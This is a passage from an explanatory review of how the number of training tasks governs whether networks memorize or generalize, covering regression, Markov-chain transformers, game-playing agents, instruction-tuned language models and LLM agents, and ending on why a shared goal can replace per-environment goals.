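The formula also relies on compressed file size, which Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge is a crude measure of how simple a solution is for a transformer. It does not apply to the earliest part of training, before the network resembles either predictor, and they tested its output predictions only on the training tasks. Networks trained at a constant learning rate also tended to stop partway toward memorization, whereas the formula predicts that they memorize fully. Gradually reducing the learning rate brought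 them closer to the predicted path, but the improvement was sensitive to the details of training.

### Where the race and the trade-off disagree

In both accounts, memorizing gets slower or harder as M grows, while the general solution stays about equally hard to learn. Neither account requires the network to run out of capacity. Reddy is an author of both papers, and the two accounts partly describe the same process at different levels, but they make different predictions in several places.

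The race and the trade-off accounts make different predictions for training on only a few tasks. On the race account, the MLP quickly memorizes the labels and the network never learns to copy. On the trade-off account, the network should reach the general solution first, even if only briefly, whenever that solution is simpler. The small regression network of Raventós and colleagues fits the trade-off better, because below its threshold it moved toward ridge before turning to dMMSE. Item labelling fits the race better. In three of their item-labelling conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks memorized small sets of items more than their formula predicted. They corrected for this by multiplying the estimated size of the general predictor's code by five.

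They take the mismatch to mean that copying is more complex for a transformer than the compressed code suggests. It could equally mean that copying is simple but training takes a long time to find it. The adjusted formula cannot be used to distinguish these explanations, because it has no separate term for that time.

An experiment can distinguish the two explanations by slowing the learning of the general circuit without changing the network's design or the data. The losses of the two predictors and the size of their compressed code stay the same, so the trade-off formula gives no reason for the threshold to move, but the race explanation predicts that it will rise. Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of one component of the general circuit in networks trained on Markov chains, and the number of chains needed for generalization roughly doubled. When they instead sped up memorization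 by giving part of the network a label identifying the current chain, the number rose about tenfold. These results are the most direct evidence for a race, although Gibson and colleagues attribute a second, higher threshold in the same networks to limited capacity.

Defenders of the trade-off could reply that the starting preference for a strategy should depend on how easily training finds it, as well as on how short its code is. That would make the two accounts compatible, but the formula would lose its main attraction, which is that one can estimate complexity without studying how the network learns.

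The trade-off and the race also predict different behavior in individual runs near the threshold. The trade-off formula contains no random seed, so it gives every run with the same M and training time the same mixture of the two strategies. In the race, some runs memorize and others copy. The item-labelling and scrambled-digit experiments found mostly such splits between runs. In regression, however, networks near the switch often gave predictions between those of dMMSE and ridge regression, as a mixture would. This may be because a network can improve gradually as it approaches ridge regression, while copying gives almost no benefit until attention has become quite selective. If so, the race should matter most when the general method is hard to discover, and the trade-off when it is easy.

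The accounts also disagree about what happens after the general solution appears. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, the network never loses its ability to copy unless weight decay or something similar weakens the attention layer. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, memorization eventually takes over if it still has any advantage in training loss, with or without weight decay, though this may take far longer than anyone would train a network.

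## Does the general solution last if training continues?

Often it does not. Over a certain range of M, a network learns the general solution first and the memorizing one later, even though the training tasks stay the same. This is called transient generalization, and *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* described it in regression as "forgetting". Forgetting occurred at every network size and learning rate tested there, and with 2^8 to 2^11 tasks it was greater in larger networks. It is less clear whether every network would eventually memorize, as the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues implies, or whether some never would.

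### A path that bends toward ridge

Carroll and colleagues trained regression networks with 23 finite values of M, the number of training tasks, and with an unlimited supply of tasks. With 16 to 128 tasks, error on new tasks fell toward that of ridge and then rose to that of dMMSE. The rise began later for larger M, after 2,570 steps with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. With 182 and 256 tasks, the error had risen only part of the way to dMMSE's when training ended at step 150,000.

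To compare whole training runs, they gave every network the same 512 sequences, all from one task that was in every finite training set. A network makes 16 predictions per sequence, so 8,192 numbers describe its behavior at any point in training. They recorded these numbers at about 2,200 points in each run, then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the numbers vary most, to plot each run as a path on a two-dimensional map.

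One axis of the map mostly tracks training progress. The other aligns with the difference between dMMSE and ridge, although the analysis used neither predictor. With few tasks, the path goes straight to dMMSE. As the number of tasks, M, grows, the path bends further toward ridge before turning to dMMSE. Above the threshold, it goes to ridge and stays there.

The map accounts for only 27.5% of the variation, and this kind of analysis can produce smooth curves with turning points even from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues trust the turning point because it coincides with the lowest error on new tasks, which they measured separately.

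### Accuracy against simplicity

Their explanation comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that applies to neural networks. It gives each candidate solution a free energy:

free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the solution's average loss. The local learning coefficient λ measures the solution's complexity, roughly the number of weights it effectively uses. A Bayesian learner favors the solution with the lowest free energy. Since n grows much faster than ln n, accuracy matters more relative to complexity as the number of examples increases.

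Suppose, with made-up numbers, that dMMSE has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge and a λ 50 higher. Ridge then has the lower free energy until 0.01n exceeds 50 ln n, at about 54,500 examples. If a larger M halves the difference in loss and doubles the difference in λ, ridge keeps the lower free energy until about 248,000 examples. With very few tasks, dMMSE should be both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so training should not approach ridge first.

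To estimate λ, Carroll and colleagues moved each trained network's weights slightly at random and measured how much the loss rose. Among networks that ended near dMMSE, λ increased with M and first exceeded the value for ridge at about the point where transience began. The difference in loss shrank with M, as the explanation requires. But λ unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks, which may mean that those networks only partly implemented dMMSE. No network above the threshold had memorized the training tasks, so there was no memorizing solution to measure.

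The free-energy account, like the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, implies that with enough training, networks will memorize at every M. Yet Carroll and colleagues' networks with 362 or more tasks stayed near ridge. These networks may have become too rigid to change. Estimates of λ fell in all the networks late in training, very roughly when those near the threshold would have had to start moving toward dMMSE. In earlier work on a similar network, many weights collapsed toward zero during such a decline.

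### Generalizing as a halfway stage

Turnbull and Simon found transience in their simple model without attention, which cannot form circuits. In their theory, this model learns the memorizing predictor piece by piece as the training set grows, starting with the simplest polynomials. The first piece depends only on the mean of the training tasks, the next mainly on their variance, and later ones on finer statistics. A Gaussian is fully described by its mean and variance, so a model that has learned only the early pieces makes roughly the same predictions as the general predictor.

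The two training tasks w = +1 and w = −1 have mean 0 and variance 1, like the standard normal distribution. They differ from it in higher-order statistics such as the average fourth power, which is 1 for the two tasks and 3 for the normal distribution. A model that has learned only the mean and variance can't distinguish these tasks from the normal distribution, so it treats w = 0.3 as an ordinary task. Once it learns the higher-order statistics, its estimates move toward +1 or −1.

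For 16 tasks in five dimensions, the theory matched trained models up to 50,000 sequences, where the experiments stopped. Its predictions beyond that, up to a trillion sequences, are untested. A test on transformers supports the idea more directly. Removing the higher-order statistics from the training tasks, without changing M, substantially delayed memorization.

Turnbull and Simon conclude that how long the general solution lasts depends on how closely the training tasks' statistics match a Gaussian's, not on the number of tasks, M. In most experiments the two increase together, because a larger random sample of tasks usually matches the Gaussian more closely. But their result means that networks trained on two task sets with the same M can lose the general solution at very different times.

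### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

Researchers can follow the change inside a transformer by training it on Markov chains. A chain on ten symbols is a table of 100 probabilities, one for each pair of current and next symbol. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by sets of 4 to 2,048 such chains. They found four prediction methods, which differ in what the network takes from the sequence and whether it relies on memorized chains.

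| | Uses symbol frequencies | Uses pairs of neighboring symbols |
|---|---|---|
| General | Predicts each symbol as often as it has occurred | Predicts what has usually followed the current symbol |
| Memorizing | Identifies the training chain from the frequencies, then uses its stored table | Identifies the training chain from the pairs, then uses its stored table |

If a sequence alternates between A and B, the frequency-based general method gives each a probability of about one half, while the pair-based method predicts B after every A. The pair-based method is the best of the four methods for new chains.

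Two tests distinguish the methods. The first is to shuffle a sequence, which scrambles its pairs but leaves the frequencies unchanged, so only pair-based predictions change. For the second, which detects memorization, Park and colleagues gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether the network's predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of random chains. They then mapped which method dominated at each M and each point in training.

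With about 64 to 128 training chains, the pair-based general method appeared and then slowly gave way to the pair-based memorizing method. Park and colleagues modeled each network as a weighted mixture of the four methods, with weights fitted only to its predictions on training chains. The same mixture predicted how the network's error on new chains fell and later rose. So the network loses its ability to generalize because it gradually changes how it handles familiar chains, which improves its predictions on them.

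Making the network four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for the pair-based general method from 64 to 1,024. Park and colleagues infer that memorizing develops faster in a wider network, since a wider network should be able to carry out the general method easily. When they cut the number of symbols from ten to two, the general method almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A chain on two symbols has only two free probabilities, so it is very easy to store.

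### A circuit for each solution

Gibson and colleagues reproduced these four phases and traced the circuits behind them. They replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

The pair-based general method uses an induction head, a circuit already known from language models, and does not need a stored list of chains. Suppose the sequence so far is A C B A D A C A. The first attention layer copies into each position the symbol just before it. The second layer attends to positions whose copied symbol matches the current one, A. Those positions hold C, D and C, so the circuit predicts C with probability two thirds and D with probability one third.

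The pair-based memorizing method uses what Gibson and colleagues describe as an encoder, a pool and a decoder:

1. The first attention layer and the small network after it (the first MLP) turn each pair of neighboring symbols into a list of numbers.
2. The second attention layer averages these lists over the whole sequence. The result is a "task vector", which identifies the chain.
3. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current symbol and produces the stored probabilities for that chain.

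The encoding in step 1 has to be nonlinear. If it just added together a code for each symbol, the average would show how often each symbol occurred but not which symbols occurred together.

To test this interpretation, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then made predictions that followed the first chain. Park and colleagues had already found that they could reconstruct the training chains' tables from a network's MLP neurons while it was memorizing, but not while it was using the pair-based general method.

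If memorized tasks are stored mainly in the MLPs, it may be possible to remove them and recover some of the general solution. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tried this with three-layer transformers that had first generalized and then memorized a set of regression tasks. In the middle layer's MLP, they kept only the combinations of weights with the highest Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in its weights. The network got worse on its training tasks but recovered about half of the performance it had lost on new tasks since its best point in training, so memorization had not completely erased the general solution. Applying the same procedure to that layer's attention only made performance worse.

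### Two thresholds

Gibson and colleagues' networks always learned the frequency-based general method first. With fewer than about 94 training chains, they then began to identify those chains, at first from frequencies and gradually from pairs. With more chains, they switched abruptly to the induction head.

A race between the induction head and the memorizing circuit sets this lower threshold. The induction head takes about the same time to form at every M above the threshold, while memorizing takes longer when there are more chains. An early lead also reinforces itself, because the network relies more on a circuit as its predictions improve, and training then changes the other circuit less. In 64 runs with 94 chains, the induction head either formed fairly early or did not form within 50,000 steps. Slowing the induction head's formation or speeding up memorization raised the threshold,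 as expected from a race.

Just above 94 chains, the general solution does not last. To measure how long it survived, Gibson and colleagues counted the steps from the formation of the induction head until the training loss fell below that of the best general predictor, which is impossible without some memorization. The interval grew with M approximately as

interval ∝ 1 / (M₂ − M)², with M₂ ≈ 7,000

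where M₂ is the proposed upper threshold. Leaving aside an extra linear term in their fit, the general solution lasts 4 times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. At 7,000 chains, the formula gives an infinite interval, so the network would never switch to memorizing.

A separate estimate comes from counting the memorized chains. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorized if the network predicted it better than the general predictor by more than a small margin. Above about 256 chains, networks memorized only some of their training chains, and the share fell as M grew. If that decline continued in a straight line, the share would reach zero at about 5,000 chains, not far from the other estimate.

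To find out what might impose such a limit, they built a smaller model with only the encoder, the averaging step and the decoder, and looked for the M at which it stopped doing better than the general predictor on training chains. This M grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100. Removing one layer from the decoder reduced M by a factor of ten, but changing the depth of the encoder made little difference. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in turning a task vector into the right table of probabilities, not in telling the chains apart.

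### Has this settled capacity against speed?

There is strong evidence that speed explains the lower threshold, and a rough estimate of storage rules out capacity as the cause. Gibson and colleagues' transformer has about 90,000 weights. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured in other transformers, it could store about 324,000 bits. Each chain has ten rows of ten probabilities, and each row must add up to 1, so 90 of the probabilities are free. For 94 chains, that is about 38 bits per free probability, far more than the network needs.

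With 7,000 chains, it leaves only half a bit. A capacity limit somewhere in the thousands is plausible, but the upper threshold remains a hypothesis. Gibson and colleagues note that the training loss keeps slowly declining, so a network that appears to be above the threshold might still memorize if trained long enough. Both estimates of where the threshold lies extrapolate from finite runs. From such runs, it is hard to tell whether the interval becomes infinite at 7,000 chains or only grows very steeply, as the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues predicts. The smaller model leaves the same doubt because its runs were limited to 400,000 steps.

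Capacity is a less convincing explanation for regression. Longer training did not move the threshold Raventós and colleagues found, just as it did not move the upper one, but their main network probably had ample room to store its tasks. If capacity was the limit there, the problem would have to be retrieving the right task from the weights. Nobody has traced the circuits of those networks to check this.

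### How much data does memorizing need?

In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) calculated how much data each solution requires, without fitting any constants to trained networks. Each task in their model is a topic, which assigns a probability to every word in a vocabulary of V words. Each document consists of words drawn independently from one of M topics. This is the urn setting of Wurgaft and colleagues with words in place of balls, so the general predictor again adds one to the count of each word.

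The calculation rests on a standard statistical result: estimating p unknown numbers from n words adds about p/2n to the loss. The general solution needs a table of V² numbers to turn word counts into predictions. It becomes worth using when the added loss falls below its advantage G over giving every word the same probability:

n ≈ V² / 2G

M does not appear in this formula. The memorizing solution needs about MV numbers, V for each topic, so it takes over at around

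n ≈ MV

With many topics, the general solution therefore comes first, and it lasts over a range of data that grows in proportion to the number of topics, M. With a vocabulary of 32 words and 512 topics, memorization begins at around 16,000 words, or 128 documents of 128 words each. With ten times as many topics, memorization takes ten times as much data, while the general solution needs no more.

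One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely. When Cagnetta and Christensen plotted the loss on training topics against n/MV, the curves for different vocabularies and numbers of topics coincided. Error on new topics rose sharply at about n = MV. They conclude that transience is inevitable as the training data grow, unless something limits the network's size or its training. The upper threshold that Gibson and colleagues propose would be such a limit.

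Cagnetta and Christensen also object to calling the later solution "memorizing" and prefer "specialized", because the network stores the topics and not the documents.

Their theory concerns the amount of data, not the number of training steps. For each amount, they searched for the best network size, learning rate and training time, so the results do not show how long a particular network would take to switch. In the Markov-chain experiments, data were not scarce by this measure. Seven thousand chains have 630,000 free probabilities, and each training step supplied about 33,000 symbols, so 20 steps supplied more symbols than probabilities to estimate. If the theory also holds for Markov chains, the general solution lasted because of how the network learned or how much it could store, not because it had too little data to memorize.

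### What "past the threshold" means

Passing the threshold can mean that a network learns the general solution at some point in training (the lower threshold) or that it keeps that solution however long training lasts (the proposed upper threshold). With 1,000 Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues' network passes only the lower threshold, so it would generalize if tested early but memorize if tested late enough.

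Some published thresholds measure when a general solution can appear, while others are closer to testing whether it lasts. He and colleagues scored each modular-arithmetic network at its best point in training, so their threshold of 256 tasks is of the first kind. The crossing point of Raventós and colleagues is closer to the second, because it marks where more data stops moving the network away from ridge. The two numbers would therefore not be directly comparable even if the tasks were the same.

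Researchers should therefore report a threshold together with the training length, and ideally with test results from several points during training. A network that memorizes at the end of training may have generalized earlier, and one that still generalizes might memorize with more training. Stopping early can preserve the general solution, but choosing when to stop requires tests on new tasks, because the training loss keeps falling while performance on new tasks gets worse.

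## Do game-playing agents and language models show a threshold too?

Agents that learn to play video games also move from memorizing to general skill as the number of training levels grows, but the best measurements show a gradual change. Small language models trained from scratch to follow written rules change much more abruptly, at a few hundred rules. More varied training often helps large pretrained models and agents built on them too, but the experiments below give no evidence of a sharp threshold for either.

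### How many levels does a game-playing agent need?

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level, has to get past obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues later altered this game for their coin experiment. A program generates each level from a number, so experimenters can make as many levels as they like. A level resembles a task because the agent can play it many times and could memorize the moves that complete it. But the agent doesn't need to infer anything from worked examples, because the obstacles are visible on the screen. The general solution is to choose moves based on what the screen shows.

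In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 game levels and on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. They compared a three-layer image-processing network with a deeper one and repeated each run five times. The table gives the average percentage of levels completed.

| Number of training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
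|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Both agents improved gradually on new levels as the number of training levels grew, with no sudden jump. With 100 training levels, they completed nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. For the deeper network, each doubling from 500 to 4,000 training levels raised the completion rate on new levels by about 5 or 6 percentage points, and by 8,000 the gap between training and new levels had almost closed. The three-layer network still had a gap of nearly 2 points at 16,000.

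Unlike the averages for scrambled digits, these averages don't seem to combine runs that memorized with runs that learned the general skill. If some runs had memorized and scored 67% while others had generalized and scored 98%, the standard deviation across five runs would be about 15 points. On new levels it was never more than 2.3 points.

The number of levels needed varied a lot between games. In randomly generated mazes, where the agent saw only the squares around it, the score on new mazes rose from 68% with 1,000 training mazes to 98% with 64,000, or about 5 points per doubling. The gap between scores on training mazes and new mazes closed only at about 128,000 mazes. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a collection of 16 games, with 100 to 100,000 levels each. Agents overfitted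 badly to small sets of levels in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

They also showed how little an agent may learn from a fixed sequence of levels. The agent always started on the first level and moved to the next only if it succeeded, so it rarely got past the twentieth. It became competent on the early levels in most games. When they then presented levels in random order, almost nothing it had learned carried over.

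Later researchers have reused this experimental design. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the number of training tasks for several kinds of planning agent, with 20 runs each. Some kinds improved consistently with more tasks, while two others behaved much as they had with 50. So the effect of adding tasks also depends on whether the agent's design lets it use them.

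### More levels can improve the training score

In regression, the general solution is somewhat less accurate on the training tasks than memorization. In games, a general solution can instead improve performance on the training levels. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, Cobbe and colleagues found that the score on training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. An agent can memorize 100 levels, but with 1,600 it apparently memorizes less well and has not yet learned enough general skill to make up for it. With many more levels, what it learns on one level helps it on others, including those in the training set.

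Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which the agent learns skills on easy levels that it needs for hard ones. Their "threshold" is the number of levels beyond which the training score improves, which may not be the number at which the agent stops memorizing. The pattern resembles the one with scrambled digits, where the runs that generalized also had lower training loss.

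Larger networks also did better on new levels. In CoinRun, after training on 2,000 levels, the deeper network completed 91% of new levels and the three-layer network completed 76%. In Cobbe and colleagues' Procgen experiments, making the network two or four times as wide improved performance on new levels, although the extra width should also make memorizing easier. This fits the earlier suggestion that extra size helps when the general method is hard to learn.

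### What a small gap leaves out

Most studies of game-playing agents measure generalization by the gap between scores on training levels and scores on new ones. The gap can be small because the agent does well on both or badly on both, and Cobbe and colleagues note that the latter happens in some of their Procgen games. In the version of CoinRun with several coins, the gap had vanished by 25,600 training levels, where agents scored 12.2, but agents trained on unlimited levels scored about 16.

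Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes comparing every score with that of an agent that presses buttons at random. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, a short run for this benchmark. In Heist, the trained agents scored 2.88 on new levels and random play scored 3.15, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Longer training raised the score on training levels to about twice that of random play but did not improve the score on new ones.

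How the agent picks its actions also matters. A policy assigns a probability to each action, and a tester can either draw actions from those probabilities or always take the most likely one. In the game Miner, the same trained agents scored 5.93 on new levels by the first method and 0.60 by the second, while random play scored 1.17. The choice of method can therefore determine whether an agent appears to have learned a general skill. Keshari did not vary the number of levels, so these results don't change any of the level counts, but they are a reason not to infer a threshold from the gap alone.

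### Pools of millions of tasks

DeepMind's XLand is a simulated 3D world in which a program generates both the terrain and the game, such as putting a black pyramid on an orange floor. The agent described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) earned some reward in every solvable test task, none of which had appeared in training. It trained only on tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it at the time. Removing this filter reduced the agent's low-percentile score across tasks by about 65%. The number of tasks a generator can produce is therefore a poor guide to how many the agent learns from.

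The successor project, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), did vary the size of the pool. Its agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), learns in context, improving over several attempts at a new task while its weights stay fixed. The researchers trained networks of two sizes on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. Both sizes did better on new tasks after training on the larger pool, and the larger network gained more. The researchers interpret this as a sign that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool.

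Two pool sizes are too few to locate a threshold, and agents in both groups already adapted to new tasks. The task totals are also less impressive than they look, because they count combinations of worlds and games. The smaller pool combines 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger one combines 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Another experiment in the same project ran for 22 billion frames. If a frame is one step, that allows about 73 million attempts at the maximum length of 300 steps. An agent choosing tasks evenly would therefore rarely meet the same combination twice, even in the smaller pool, but it would meet the same worlds and games constantly. The larger pool may have helped because it contained more worlds and games, in which case M should count those instead of their combinations.

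### An agent experiment closer to regression

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, built tasks that resemble the Markov chains of earlier experiments. Each task is a small artificial world with a list of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which sets the probabilities of moving to other states and may earn a reward. A program draws the probabilities and rewards at random, so the worlds share little structure that the network can exploit, and it has to learn each new world from experience.

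The experimenters know each world's exact rules, so they can calculate the best action in every state. The network sees a long record of an agent acting in the world, often badly, and learns to predict the best action at each step. By imitating these best actions, it learns how to improve from reward.

Wang and colleagues report that the network needed at least 10,000 different worlds before it learned new ones from experience. With too few, it only recognized worlds from its training. The more general networks also took longer to adapt, as the general predictor did in the taxi example.

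This is the closest parallel among agents to the regression threshold, and the number is within the range found for other kinds of task. But a minimum number of worlds only marks where the change happens, so we can't tell from it how abrupt the change is.

### Diversity when training never stops

Continuing to train an agent after its tasks change tests the general solution in a different way. Seth, Shah and colleagues studied this in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), using a grid world called Banyan, where an agent combines and transforms objects to make a goal object. The agent sees the goal but not the recipe. The researchers could separately vary the number of floor plans, the number of ways to assign objects to a recipe and the number of recipe structures.

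They trained agents on one set of tasks, then switched to a set of new ones. Success dropped sharply at the switch when the first set had few tasks, but the drop shrank toward zero as the number of tasks rose, whichever of the three they varied. In a second environment, where the agent pushes objects around a plane, the drop was about 0.95 after training on a single task and still about 0.5 after 1,000.

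The results were different when agents trained on ten sets in a row. With 16 floor plans and 16 recipe structures per set, success at the end of each set rose from 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, it had reached 0.79 by the third set but was only 0.81 on the tenth. However, the same agents' success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 while they trained on the other nine.

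Seth and colleagues conclude that high diversity leads the agent to refine the skills that all the sets share and neglect those specific to the latest one. This explanation is incomplete, because better shared skills should help as much on the tenth set as on the first. They suspect that early training also shapes the network in a way that later training does not undo. Larger networks, a transformer and three methods designed for continual learning all failed to restore the improvement. The main comparison used only three runs per setting, but the same pattern appeared in a physics-based game with millions of possible tasks.

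### A sharp change in following written rules

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) ran the closest thing to a controlled threshold experiment on language models in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*. They trained a small GPT-2-style transformer from scratch to apply replacement rules to strings of letters. Given the rule "an → ot" and the string "banana", it should answer "botana". Each rule is a task, and M is the number of rules in training. The input states the rule in full, so the network could either memorize what to do for each training rule or learn to apply any rule it reads.

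Every network trained on a million examples, regardless of how many rules those examples covered. Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even though they had thousands of examples of each training rule. Networks trained on 1,000 or more rules always learned to apply new ones, even with only a handful of examples per rule. Zhang and colleagues describe the transition as very sharp, putting it at about 400 rules in one part of their paper and about 500 in another.

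The threshold's position also depended on how varied the strings were. In one test, the text to be replaced could occur up to 20 times in a string. Networks trained on 500 rules, with exactly one occurrence per string, scored 0% on this test. Keeping the 500 rules but mixing five different numbers of occurrences into the training strings raised the score to 62%. With 200 rules, the score was 0% for both kinds of training strings.

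Near the threshold, performance depended on how evenly the examples were spread over the rules. With 1,000 rules, performance collapsed when a few rules took up most of the data, presumably because the network got very few examples of the others. With 10,000 or more, the same imbalance barely reduced it. The kind of rule also mattered. Networks trained only on rules with one type of repeating pattern failed on less regular rules, while training on a mixture of three types worked.

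This jump can't be equated with the regression threshold, because Zhang and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed, so their experiment does not show whether more data on the same rules would help or hurt. The score may also make the improvement look more sudden than it is. If an answer counts only when all ten letters in a string are right, and errors on each letter are independent, then raising a network's accuracy per letter from 80% to 95% to 99% raises its score from 11% to 60% to 90%.

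### Pretrained models improve without a clear step

The same team also tested models already trained on large amounts of text. They fine-tuned (further trained) the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. When trained on few different instructions, the model handled only the cases where there was nothing to replace. Training on more instructions helped it do the full task with words it had not trained on.

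Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, also tested realistic data. They fine-tuned a coding model with 6.7 billion weights on 20,000 examples and replaced some of the coding examples with general instructions. With coding examples alone, the model averaged 64.2% on four programming tests. The average rose to 67.1% with 2,000 general instructions but was only 64.5% with 5,000. The best mixture also beat the 66.4% that the model reached with 75,000 coding examples, so some variety helped more than extra coding examples did. But these differences of a few points are much smaller than the jump between 300 and 1,000 string rules.

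A general-purpose model seemed to gain more. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half of its 20,000 math, coding and reasoning problems with more varied instructions, its overall average rose from 39.1 to 44.9. Most of the gain came from a test of how precisely the model follows instructions, where its score rose from 25.3 to 43.9. Without that test, the average rose only from 47.3 to 49.0. The new data taught the model something the old data hardly contained, which explains the gain more simply than a switch from memorizing to generalizing.

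### Training language-model agents in several environments

A language-model agent acts by writing commands, for example to search a database or click on a web page. Developers increasingly train such agents by reinforcement learning, in environments that differ from one another far more than levels of a game do. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between methods that add recorded attempts, methods that add tasks and methods that add environments. An online shop with 10,000 shopping requests counts as one environment but 10,000 tasks.

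In one experiment, training in a single environment was enough for agents to learn a general solution. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes training small language models to answer questions by searching a fictional universe. The universe never changed, so the agents could have memorized its facts. But they did about as well in two new universes that shared no facts with it, one the same size and one ten times larger. In both, they also adjusted the number of searches to the difficulty of the question much as they had in training.

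If each universe counts as a task, the threshold here is at most one task. This number is hard to compare with the thousands of levels in CoinRun, because one universe supplies many questions and the models could already read, write and follow instructions before this training.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) treats the number of environments as something to scale up, like the amount of data. It compares two versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, one trained on 25,000 real problems from programming contests and the other on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments. Three of the environments required different kinds of reasoning about programs, and the fourth involved fuzzing, a form of software testing. The second model did better on mathematics, which neither had trained on, and solved more programming problems when allowed ten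 attempts at each. Because the models' problems also came from different sources, the comparison can't show how much the number of environments contributed.

Training in a narrow set of environments can also do harm. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that in preliminary experiments, agents' scores in new environments fell while their scores in the training environments rose. These score curves would resemble those of transient generalization, except that the agents lost general abilities gained in pretraining rather than earlier in the same training run.

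These studies all use far fewer environments than the earlier experiments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* uses four. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses five: a shopping site, question answering with a search engine, household chores, a grid world and crafting items in Minecraft. Four or five environments are too few to reveal either a threshold in the hundreds or a gradual curve.

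### What makes a threshold hard to measure here

For regression, the dMMSE estimator gives the exact predictions of a perfect memorizer. For a game like CoinRun, experimenters know the training levels, but they have no formula for how an agent that had memorized them would play a new one. It might repeat moves from the most similar level, and some of those moves would work. If scores on new levels rise as the number of training levels grows, the cause could therefore be better general skill or more memorized levels to draw on. Even dMMSE, which only memorizes, does better on new tasks as the number of training tasks, M, grows.

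Nobody can list or count the tasks in the web text used to train a language model, or say whether translating a recipe and translating a contract are one task or two. The tasks also differ enormously in frequency. As in Chan and colleagues' experiment with common and rare characters, a single threshold may not describe the whole model. It may have passed the threshold for some kinds of task but not for others.

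Researchers can count the new tasks in a fine-tuning experiment, but they do not know how many related tasks the model has already seen. Using a fictional universe avoids part of this problem, because no model can have read its facts in advance. A model that succeeds there cannot be relying on facts it already knew, but its success does not show whether fine-tuning taught it to search or drew out an ability it already had.

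## Why might one shared goal replace a separate goal for each environment?

The main argument is that training reinforces a shared goal in every environment but a per-environment goal in only one, so the shared goal's advantage grows with the number of environments. In a simple mathematical model, the shared goal replaces the separate ones once the number of environments passes a threshold, though this result depends on how well each kind of learning carries over between environments.

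### What stays the same is reinforced everywhere

Suppose we train the mouse from the earlier example in many mazes. The cheese is in the top-left corner of one maze, beside a fountain in another and behind a red door in a third. The mouse can find the cheese every time by recognizing which maze it is in and going to the target it has stored for that maze (corner, fountain or door), or by looking for cheese in every maze.

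Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever contributed to an action that earned reward. Heading for a particular corner earns reward in only one maze, while looking for cheese earns it in all of them. Suppose training consists of a million episodes, divided equally among the mazes. Each stored target guides 100,000 episodes if there are 10 mazes, but only 1,000 if there are 1,000 mazes. Looking for cheese is practiced in all million episodes, however many mazes there are.

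Each new maze also adds a target to the list, and the mouse has to tell that maze apart from all the others, but the shared goal takes up the same space however many mazes there are. When the mouse first enters a maze, it has no stored target there. If it finds the cheese by looking for cheese, training strengthens the shared goal before a new target forms.

All this assumes that the mouse can already recognize cheese and plan a route to it. Otherwise there is no shared goal to reinforce, and a fixed route to the corner may be much easier to learn.

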